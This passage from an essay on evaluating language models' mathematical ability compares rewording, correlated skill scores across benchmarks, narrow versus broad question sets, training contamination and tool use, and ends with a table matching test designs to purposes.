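Testing eight wordings of 902 GSM8K questions takes about 7,200 answers per model. The same number of answers to new questions would detect an accuracy gap of about 1 point near 90%. Rewording is worth the extra answers for someone who wants to know how dependable a model is, but it is less useful for formulas. Only 106 of the questions in MATH-500 had enough valid rewordings, and a bare integral has almost no wording to change. ASyMOB's equivalence variants are the closest counterpart for formulas.

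### Do abilities rise together?

The most serious objection to a narrow set is that a precise score on one skill may predict nothing else. Another is that mathematical abilities rise together, so one overall score is enough. These objections can't both be entirely right. If skill at integration predicts little else, an overall score can't stand in for it, but if it predicts nearly everything, a thousand integrals are an easy way to test general ability.

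There is good evidence that models strong in one mathematical ability tend to be strong in others. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between the AIME and two other contests. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and FrontierMath's Tier 4 across 28 models, even though language models wrote the ArXivMath questions and mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath ones.

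As with the MathCAMPS grades, such correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in strength. If each score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to the test, a correlation of 0.95 means that the general part has 19 times the variance of the specific part. Among models close enough in strength that the spread in general ability is a quarter as large, the variance of the general part falls to a sixteenth. The variance of the specific part stays the same, so the correlation drops to about 0.54. The two tests would then often disagree about which of two leading models is better.

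Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows such a disagreement. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into an overall capabilities index and calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering. In September 2026, Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two specialised scores is larger than the four-point gap between first and third place overall. In most generations, Claude models had also scored higher in software engineering and lower in maths than they did overall, although the maths gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

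Maths and software are much further apart than integrals and limits, so this is only indirect evidence about narrow mathematical skills. MathArena's results are more direct. In BrokenArXiv, another of its sets, models are told to prove claims that recent papers have shown to be false, and they get full marks for pointing out that a claim is false. A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would get 66.7%. Over the same three editions, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 84% on ArXivMath and DeepSeek V4.1 averaged 43%. On BrokenArXiv, Gemini averaged 48% and DeepSeek 49%. A single mathematical ability doesn't explain these scores, though BrokenArXiv also measures candour.

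The ArXivLean results are another apparent exception, but a weaker one. Opus 5.5 solved 25 problems (47.2%) and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19 (35.8%), although Sol ranked first on the other sets. Opus's lead is statistically significant only if it solved every problem that Sol did.

The statistical models used to choose questions don't settle the matter either. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* reports that fitting one ability to all six benchmarks worked worse than fitting a separate ability to each. Statistical models that fitted several abilities at once also did worse, so the result may reflect how hard these models are to fit.

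One overall score is therefore probably enough to rank models of very different strength. Among the strongest models, differences on a particular skill can be as large as the gap in their overall scores. A narrow question set can measure those differences if it passes the same tests of reliability and distinctness as any subscore.

Harder tests can also be criticised as narrow. Seven of the 68 Erdős problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Epoch AI warns that the collection isn't a sample of all mathematics. It expects progress on these problems to be "at least somewhat correlated" with general progress in maths, but isn't certain.

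### Filling up, training and software

Narrow sets saturate too, as ASyMOB's questions on limits nearly had for the best models. But a saturated narrow set shows that the models can do questions of that kind, so a tester can move on to another skill, such as integrals. With a score of 97% on a broad test, the errors could be scattered across skills or all in one.

Developers can also train for a narrow set, and the pipeline that generates its questions can easily supply the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their own pipeline on older papers and collected almost 6,000 questions. After training on a larger model's answers to these questions, a small Qwen model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv.

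A generator of integrals would make targeted training easier still. If the model also improved on integrals from new seeds, it would have learned a real skill, and the score would still be a valid measure of integration. But the score would no longer be evidence of other abilities, because the model would have gained one skill without the others that usually come with it. Testers who use a narrow score as a proxy for general ability should therefore keep checking it against other tests.

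Software raises a different doubt, since a model can call a computer algebra system that does many integrals. It makes sense to test models with the tools that people will give them. Since August 2026, MathArena has let every model run Python and the algebra system SageMath on ArXivMath, without internet access. Tools don't make hard mathematics easy. Models attempting the Erdős problems can use SageMath and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but Astra still failed 66 of the 68.

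Testing a skill without tools still helps explain failures. Burnham notes that tests of whole practical tasks show that AI systems fail but not why, and that one possible cause is poor reasoning about problems that arise during the task. A narrow set can test for a particular cause directly, but someone must first have a reason to suspect it.

### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main cost |
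| --- | --- | --- |
| To see whether AI can add to mathematics | Open problems | Most scores are zero, so they rank almost nothing |
| To rule out memorised answers | New questions every month | Few questions, and constant work to replace them |
| To track a model during training | Adaptive questions | Needs results from earlier models, preferably stronger ones |
| To see how dependable a model is | Many wordings of each question | Seven to ten times as many answers |
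| To detect a change in one skill | A narrow set with many seeds | Gives little information about other skills |
| To choose a model for varied mathematical work | A broad set at the right difficulty | Skill scores are imprecise, and the set will fill up |

A designer can combine several of these approaches. A set of integrals could have new seeds each quarter, a wide range of difficulty and an adaptive rule for choosing questions. People would still need to write and check the seeds, and the results would still apply only to integrals.
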